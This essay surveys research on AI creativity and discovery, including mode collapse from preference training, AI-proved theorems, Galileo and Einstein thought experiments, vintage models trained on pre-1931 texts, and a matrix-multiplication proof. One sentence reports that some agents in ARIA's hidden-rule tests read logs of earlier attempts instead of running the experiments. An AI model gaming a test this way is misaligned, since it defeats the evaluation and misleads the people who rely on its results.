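According to Neuroscience News, a study in *PNAS Nexus* found that a single answer from a language model often beats the average person's on creativity tests, but that models keep offering the same ideas when asked again. People who see only one answer may not notice the repetition. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish.

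Training on human preferences could explain much of this, because even a slight preference for familiar metaphors could make the others rare. Suppose a base model uses the river in 40% of its metaphors and six others in 10% each, and raters prefer the river to any of the others 55% of the time. By the same calculation as for raters who prefer agreement, ideal training with a penalty strength of β = 0.1 would raise the river's share from 40% to 83%.

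It is unclear how much of the real effect arises this way, because most of the models in these comparisons had been through post-training. Giving the same requests to base models and their post-trained versions would show how much. Preference training can't be the only cause of repetition, since Gemma repeated itself without it in Nagarajan and colleagues' tests. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that developers may use similar data, or train on text from one another's models.

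Different instructions can reduce the repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among answers with an identifiable idea, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance, and there were many more answers in which the labelling model could not identify an idea. The instructions clearly made the wording more varied and the most common idea less dominant, but they may not have produced more ideas.

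### A new proof and a missing training method

Two results from October 2026 seem to conflict. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported that two models failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

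One might have expected the proof to be harder than the training method, because the proof had to be new to the world and the method only had to be new to the models. The proof is also a direct counterexample to the claim that models can't produce theories or theorems that appear after their training data ends. It solved a problem that specialists had worked on for decades, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can't rise above amateur level.

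The proof is one of several successes. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems in fields from geometry to cryptography.

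These systems had far more than next-token training. Pretraining gave them most of their knowledge of definitions, earlier theorems and methods of proof. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can make a model reliable enough to finish a long chain of reasoning, and can teach it to abandon an approach that isn't working. Nobody can tell from a finished proof how much each stage contributed.

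The general-purpose reasoning model that solved the unit distance problem had no special software for searching through proof strategies. For the August problems, the tokens needed to find all the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the price of one of OpenAI's public models. That is enough for a lot of reasoning but far too little to find proofs by trying strings at random, so the model must already have given useful steps a fairly high probability.

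In the August results, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then translated each one into Lean so that a program could verify it. Lean therefore confirmed the proofs but didn't help the model find them. People posed the problems, so the results show originality in solving problems but not in choosing them.

Experiments on training methods show less originality. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. The starting method took 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients of their best solutions all resembled ones in the published literature. The solutions could still show combinational creativity, since a new mixture of known techniques can be valuable.

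Claude Fable 5 was among the best models in this test but did much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in Epoch AI's test, so neither result should be treated as a general measure of how original a model is.

The difference between mathematics and training methods may come partly from feedback. A model can check a step in a proof by reasoning about it, but it has to run an experiment to find out whether a training method works, and the result may be due to chance. Prime Intellect found that models differed in which experiments they chose, how carefully they carried them out and how they interpreted noisy results. A model could have a good idea and discard it after one unlucky run. The results in the two fields also came from different models, so some of the difference may only reflect how capable those models were.

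In Boden's terms, a proof of an existing conjecture is mainly exploratory, because it must follow rules mathematicians already accept. A better training method can come from combining known techniques. Transformational creativity often requires a model to reject something that nearly all of its training texts take for granted, but neither of these tasks does.

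## Discoveries that contradict the training texts

Some of the most famous discoveries in science contradicted almost everything people had written about their subject. A system that learns to predict what people write seems especially unlikely to make a discovery like that, even if it can solve hard problems within an accepted theory.

### A language model in 1633

Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, imagine a language model trained on everything published by 1633, the year the Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. Most of the astronomy in its corpus would come from Aristotle, Ptolemy and textbooks based on them, which put the Earth at the centre. These texts would far outnumber Copernicus's book, even if the corpus included it. The model would therefore call Galileo's view delusional if asked about it. It would be more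 likely to endorse the astrology of Tycho Brahe, whose writings on the subject were popular. Felin and Holweg conclude that a language model's true statements are only a by-product of how often people have made them.

They are probably right about the answer a base model would give to a neutral question. Earth-centred astronomy was false but coherent, and most texts supported it. Krestnikov's small models also favoured a consistent false rule when most of their training data followed it. But a base model's answer depends on the context. Given the first half of a letter by Johannes Kepler, who agreed with Copernicus, it would predict the rest better by keeping the Sun at the centre. Training would therefore reward it for learning the Copernican arguments, although it would rarely produce them unprompted.

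Whether the model could work out who was right depends on the recorded observations. By 1633 these included Galileo's report that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. In Ptolemy's system, Venus is always nearer to the Earth than the Sun is, and close to the line between the Earth and the Sun, so it could never look more than half lit, but Galileo had seen it almost full. A model that could reason about the geometry could have concluded from the texts alone that Ptolemy was wrong, however many authors agreed with him.

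It could not have shown in the same way that the Earth moves. If e, s and p are the positions of the Earth, the Sun and a planet, the planet's position relative to the Earth is

p − e = (p − s) + (s − e)

The left side fits Copernicus's system, in which the Earth and the planet both move. The right side fits Brahe's, in which the planet circles the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth. The two sides are always equal, so neither the planets' apparent positions nor their phases could decide between the two systems. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, but astronomers had looked for this shift without finding it and did not measure it until the 1830s. A careful reader in 1633 therefore had good reason to reject Ptolemy but no decisive reason to prefer Copernicus to Brahe.

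Unlike the imagined model, Galileo could build a telescope and look. He also believed that the Earth moved before he had much evidence for it, and told Kepler so in 1597, more than a decade before he used a telescope. Felin and Holweg call a belief that goes beyond the existing evidence a "data-belief asymmetry". They think new knowledge depends on such beliefs because they lead people to look for new evidence. Their main example is powered flight. Centuries of failed attempts suggested that it was impossible, but the Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments to solve it.

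These examples can mislead because we know how they turned out. Many people have held on to beliefs despite contrary evidence, and most of them were wrong. Galileo himself was wrong that the Earth's motion causes the tides, which was his favourite proof that it moves. Felin and Holweg object that the model couldn't have distinguished Galileo's apparent delusion from Brahe's real one, but most educated people of the time couldn't either. The Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* compares the model's imagined verdict with that of the Inquisition's advisers, who called the theory "foolish and absurd in philosophy". A model trained on what a typical scholar had read would probably have produced a typical scholar's conclusion.

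*A Review of “Theory Is All You Need” by Felin and Holwig* (2024) replies that a prompt can give a model unorthodox beliefs. Claude 3 Sonnet first denied that a table is conscious, but when told to answer as a creative scientist, it suggested that the table might have some basic awareness. This example shows only that unorthodox claims are easy to produce, while it is hard to choose which of them deserve years of work.

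The review argues more convincingly that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a system that can predict the next word in a text might also learn to choose the next action in an experiment. AI agents now run their own experiments, as they did in the tests on training methods. The review also agrees with Felin and Holweg that a model that can't act on the world can't produce new knowledge about it. That seems too strong, because a model could learn that a popular theory is wrong just by reasoning about what others had observed, as the example of the phases of Venus shows.

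### Einstein's jump

Sometimes the observations give almost no reason to doubt the accepted theory. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that Albert Einstein's general relativity, the 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, was a discovery of this kind. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds:

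- Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in a bag are white, a bean from the bag is white.
- Induction finds a rule from many cases, for example by taking out bean after bean and seeing that all of them are white.
- Abduction guesses at an explanation for something surprising. If there are white beans on the table, perhaps they came from the bag.

The argument then has four premises:

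1. Before 1915, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly, so there was almost no error to learn from.
2. General relativity therefore can't have come from induction. Its basic assumptions can't have come from deduction either, because deduction starts from assumptions.
3. Einstein found them by abduction, and he did it by imagining physical experiences.
4. Language models can do induction and deduction, but they have no physical experience to draw on, so they can't make this jump.

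The imagined experience in the third premise is usually set in a lift. A physicist stands in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. When she lets go of some objects, the floor moves up to meet them, and to her they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would under gravity. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same, which is called the equivalence principle. He had the basic idea in 1907 and called it the happiest thought of his life.

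Zahavy is right that the errors in Newton's theory were tiny. Measurements had shown that a body's weight is proportional to its inertia to within about one part in a billion, as the theory assumes. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, which turned by 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory predicted, or about one part in 12.5 million of the angle Mercury travels in that time. Astronomers had tried to explain the difference with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan.

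Newton's theory of gravity conflicted with another theory as well as with measurements. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, but Einstein's special relativity of 1905 doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. Anyone could find this contradiction by comparing texts. Zahavy accepts that a conflict between theories started Einstein's search, and that an AI could plausibly notice such conflicts. Einstein was also thinking about Mercury by 1907, when he wrote in a letter that he hoped to explain its orbit.

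The argument also depends on treating two kinds of error as one. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts what physicists write, not how badly Newton's theory predicts the planets. Even a large anomaly would not push the model towards a new theory during training unless somebody had already written about that theory. If a model produces a new idea, it does so while generating text, using skills it learned in training. That is probably how GPT-6 Astra detected the newly refuted claims.

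A clear error signal isn't always enough to lead to a new theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and found nothing. According to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel, which would cancel the expected effect. A learner trained only to fit the data could have stopped at his explanation. This supports Zahavy's broader view that scientists need something besides prediction error to choose between theories.

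Einstein's assumptions can't have come from deduction, but they could have come from search, which involves proposing assumptions, working out what follows and discarding the ones that fail. Zahavy describes much of Einstein's work from 1912 to 1915 in this way. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations in 1913, rejected them because of a mistake, and needed two more years to get back to them. Zahavy thinks a modern model could do this kind of search and might have found the mistake.

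Zahavy quotes Einstein as saying that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. This is evidence about how Einstein found the equivalence principle, but it doesn't show that nobody could find it another way. The principle rests on the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate, which was already in physics textbooks, and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift can be described in a few sentences.

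The best evidence for Zahavy's last premise is the transformer that predicted planets' paths without learning Newton's laws, but unlike a language model, it had no explanations or arguments to learn from. To remedy this, Zahavy proposes connecting AI systems to world models, which are learned simulations of physical surroundings that a system can act in. The system could then cut the lift's cable and see what happens. But the simulation would only show the objects reaching the floor together, without supplying Einstein's contribution, the idea of treating this as real gravity.

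So the argument doesn't establish that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a jump, but it does point to how little current training rewards doubting a theory that fits nearly all the data.

### Choosing what to question

The sociologist of science Collins argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that the difficulty lies in deciding what counts as data. In the 1980s, researchers said that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. According to Collins, it had only found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws. Kepler had to decide what was signal and what was noise in raw observations. Collins thinks computers can make real discoveries where scientists already agree on the objects and rules, as in chess, mathematics or protein folding, but not where scientists are still arguing about what to look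 for.

On this view, human intelligence belongs to groups more than to brains. Nobody spoke English before there was a group of English speakers, and no single speaker controls how the language develops. When scientists discover something unexpected, they invent new language together to describe it, and a model trained on their past writing isn't part of that group.

A model can easily invent a word, so Collins's argument has to be about whether scientists would adopt it, which depends partly on the scientists themselves. If they started using a model's terms and arguing with its proposals, the model would be taking part in at least some of the group's work. Collins's argument is stronger for laboratory science, where scientists never write down much of their judgment about noisy results.

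In a 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, compares today's models to obedient students who do very well on questions with known answers but don't ask whether the textbook is wrong. Training with verifiable rewards has this bias because developers need a question and a way to check the answer before they can give a reward. The tests with newly refuted theorems showed that the best models can now reject a false claim when asked to prove it, but a person still chose which claim to examine.

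### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested an experiment that could show who is right. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could discover general relativity. Hassabis regards this as a test for artificial general intelligence. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) describes the proposal in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article that draws on Philip Ball's report in *Nature*.

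Einstein had published the equivalence principle by 1911, so a complete corpus ending that year would include the idea that Zahavy considers the jump. A model that found the final equations from that corpus would have done impressive work, but mostly the part that Zahavy already thinks a modern model could do. To test whether a model could make the jump, the corpus would have to end before 1907.

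A more detailed proposal, known as the Einstein test, would work for any major discovery:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a team of testers.
2. A committee of experts picks a past breakthrough that the system hasn't seen and collects the knowledge available before it. The testers make sure that the system has learned from nothing else.
3. The testers tell the system which problems scientists of the time faced, without hinting at the solution.
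4. The system can ask for experimental results, and the experts supply any that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. Beyond that, it can design experiments of its own for the experts to carry out.

The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. Because the system can request observations, the test addresses Felin and Holweg's complaint that a model can't check its texts against the world. But the testers still choose the problem, which is the step that Collins and Wolf consider hardest. We could also conclude little from a single failure, because nearly all of the thousands of physicists who could read the same journals in 1911 would have failed too.

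### Models trained only on old texts

Nobody has yet run the full test, but several developers have built vintage models, which are language models trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained one with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity when given observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

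The model favoured classical concepts, and further training on physics texts strengthened this tendency, as one would expect from next-token training, because the physics texts of the time were classical. After training with rewards, the model gave some partly correct answers. Zhang Jiaxin reports one in which light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in packets of energy, now called photons. However, the model didn't develop such ideas further, and usually it just imitated the language of old books. It did no better with general relativity, although Hla had given it the lift thought experiment, which contains much of the reasoning that leads to the theory.

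Even the partly correct answers are weak evidence of discovery, because the judge that scored them was a modern language model trained on texts about quantum mechanics. Suppose the vintage model writes eight answers and the judge rewards the one closest to modern physics. Each choice can pass on up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so thousands of choices could teach the vintage model a lot about what modern physicists believe. The vintage model might then mention pulses of light because such answers had earned rewards, without inferring anything from the observations.

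Hla also released *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. Its corpus covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity, so researchers can test the model for both of Einstein's theories.

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford described a much larger vintage model in *Introducing talkie*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of mostly English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer Alan Turing described in 1936.

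Researchers showed vintage models a few examples of Python, a programming language created decades after the models' training cutoff, and asked them for new programs. Given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, one model, talkie, wrote the function that decodes it. This took only one change, from a plus sign to a minus sign, but talkie had to choose the right character to change. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or small changes to the examples. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. Still, the results show that a model can write correct programs in a language that appears nowhere in its training text.

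*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces another model, TypewriterLM, and compares several vintage models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams.

| Model | Texts up to | Parameters | Tokens in the corpus | Score on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's first model | 1900 | 3.3 billion | About 22 billion | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% |
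| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% |

Guessing would score about 25%, and Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4%. The comparison is a little unfair, because some questions use words or facts from after a model's cutoff. Levine and colleagues trained a modern version of talkie with the same design and amount of computation, and found that removing such questions from their own tests roughly halved its lead over talkie. But a model that gets most easy school questions wrong was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics, so Hla's negative result is almost no evidence about whether a stronger model could.

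### Why old texts make a difficult corpus

Vintage models are weak partly because little old text has been preserved in a usable form. K2-Horizon was trained on 22 trillion tokens, about a thousand times as many as Hla's first model. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much better than current vintage models but far weaker than the systems that now prove new theorems.

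Text quality is also a problem, because everything has to be scanned from paper and the software that transcribes the scans makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30% as efficient as training on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the experiment.

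The other difficulty is leakage, where information from after the cutoff gets into the training data. Old books often have later introductions, footnotes or library stamps, and catalogues give some modern books the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but talkie's output still included information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. If such a model produced a scientific idea from after its cutoff, researchers would have to rule out that the idea was in its training data.

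Training a vintage model to answer questions can cause more leakage. A modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged talkie's answers during part of its post-training, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this kind of training. To limit leakage, Luo and colleagues required every answer in TypewriterLM's training examples to use only words from an old source passage, plus a short list of common function words. This keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, though a modern model still helped write and select some of the examples.

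A model's knowledge also tapers off before its training cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model trained on classical Chinese texts up to 1840. The researchers tested its knowledge of each year by measuring the probability it assigned to histories compiled later. That probability fell gradually, starting before 1840, rather than suddenly at the cutoff, because the court chronicles that make up most of the later training material stop in 1820, and officials compiled the next set only in 1856. The same could happen in physics. A corpus that ends in 1905 will contain many books about the science of 1880 but few about the experiments of 1904, which a discoverer would need most.

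Some researchers avoid historical texts altogether. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, turn known discoveries into puzzles without the field's technical terms and ask modern models to reconstruct the solutions. This makes it harder to recite an answer, but a model might still recognise the idea. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes tests in which AI agents must work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds, so the answer isn't in any book. But when logs from earlier attempts were accessible, some agents tried to read them instead of doing the experiments.

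### A proof that most experts did not expect

One recent result about how quickly a computer can multiply matrices contradicted what most texts on the subject led readers to expect. The method taught in schools and universities takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, which are square tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix takes about n^2.81 steps, since log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81. The smallest exponent that any method can approach is called the matrix multiplication exponent, or ω.

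The exponent of matrix multiplication can't be less than 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries and a computer has to write down each one. Decades of work had brought the best known method down to about n^2.37 steps, and many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a 111-page paper showing that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying matrices with a million rows would then take about 3 × 10^13 steps, compared with 10^12 if the exponent were 2.

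The proof has two halves. In October, OpenAI published a method with exponent 9/4, and Shpilka (2026) soon gave an independent account of it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. This was a large improvement, but in the direction researchers expected. The surprise was the November half, which proves that no method can do better. Earlier lower bounds were only fixed multiples of n², so they were compatible with an exponent of 2.

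This is strong evidence against Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model can only repeat the prevailing view. Texts on matrix multiplication present 2 as the likely answer, so a model that gave the most frequent answer in those texts would have given 2. The case differs somewhat from Galileo's because those texts call 2 a conjecture, while the astronomy books of 1633 mostly treated the Earth's position as settled. OpenAI's system also had much more than next-token training. Felin and Holweg were describing the models of 2024, and they accept that later systems might reason in ways those models could not.

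It is less clear that the result answers Zahavy, who had already said that AI was rapidly mastering deduction and whose proposal about physical simulation applies only to the physical sciences. The proof is a deduction from axioms that mathematicians already accept. Go Check Yourself confirmed this in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). It rebuilt the Lean version of the proof using only Lean's standard mathematical library, and two separate checking programs accepted it.

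But finding a proof of this kind takes more than following rules. The rules determine which steps are allowed, but not which of the countless allowed steps are useful. Finding a long proof usually means guessing at intermediate statements and sometimes defining new objects, which is a lot like abduction. Zahavy himself says that mathematics also needs the jump. According to Zhang Jiaxin, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan saw something similar in May's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which he considers real conceptual progress because the model introduced some small new abstractions. Mullainathan adds that, unlike Einstein, the model was still combining ideas from the existing literature.

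Mathematics also makes it easier to disagree with everyone, because a proof is valid however many experts expected the opposite. Galileo and Einstein couldn't prove their theories this way. They had to decide that an unproven idea was worth pursuing while the accepted theory still worked well, and then find observations that could distinguish the two.

Researchers could set an AI system that task today, using everything scientists now know. Leakage would not matter, because no text contains the answer. But they might have to wait a long time to find out whether the system was right. Einstein, for example, finished general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first confirmed its prediction about the bending of starlight during the solar eclipse of 1919.
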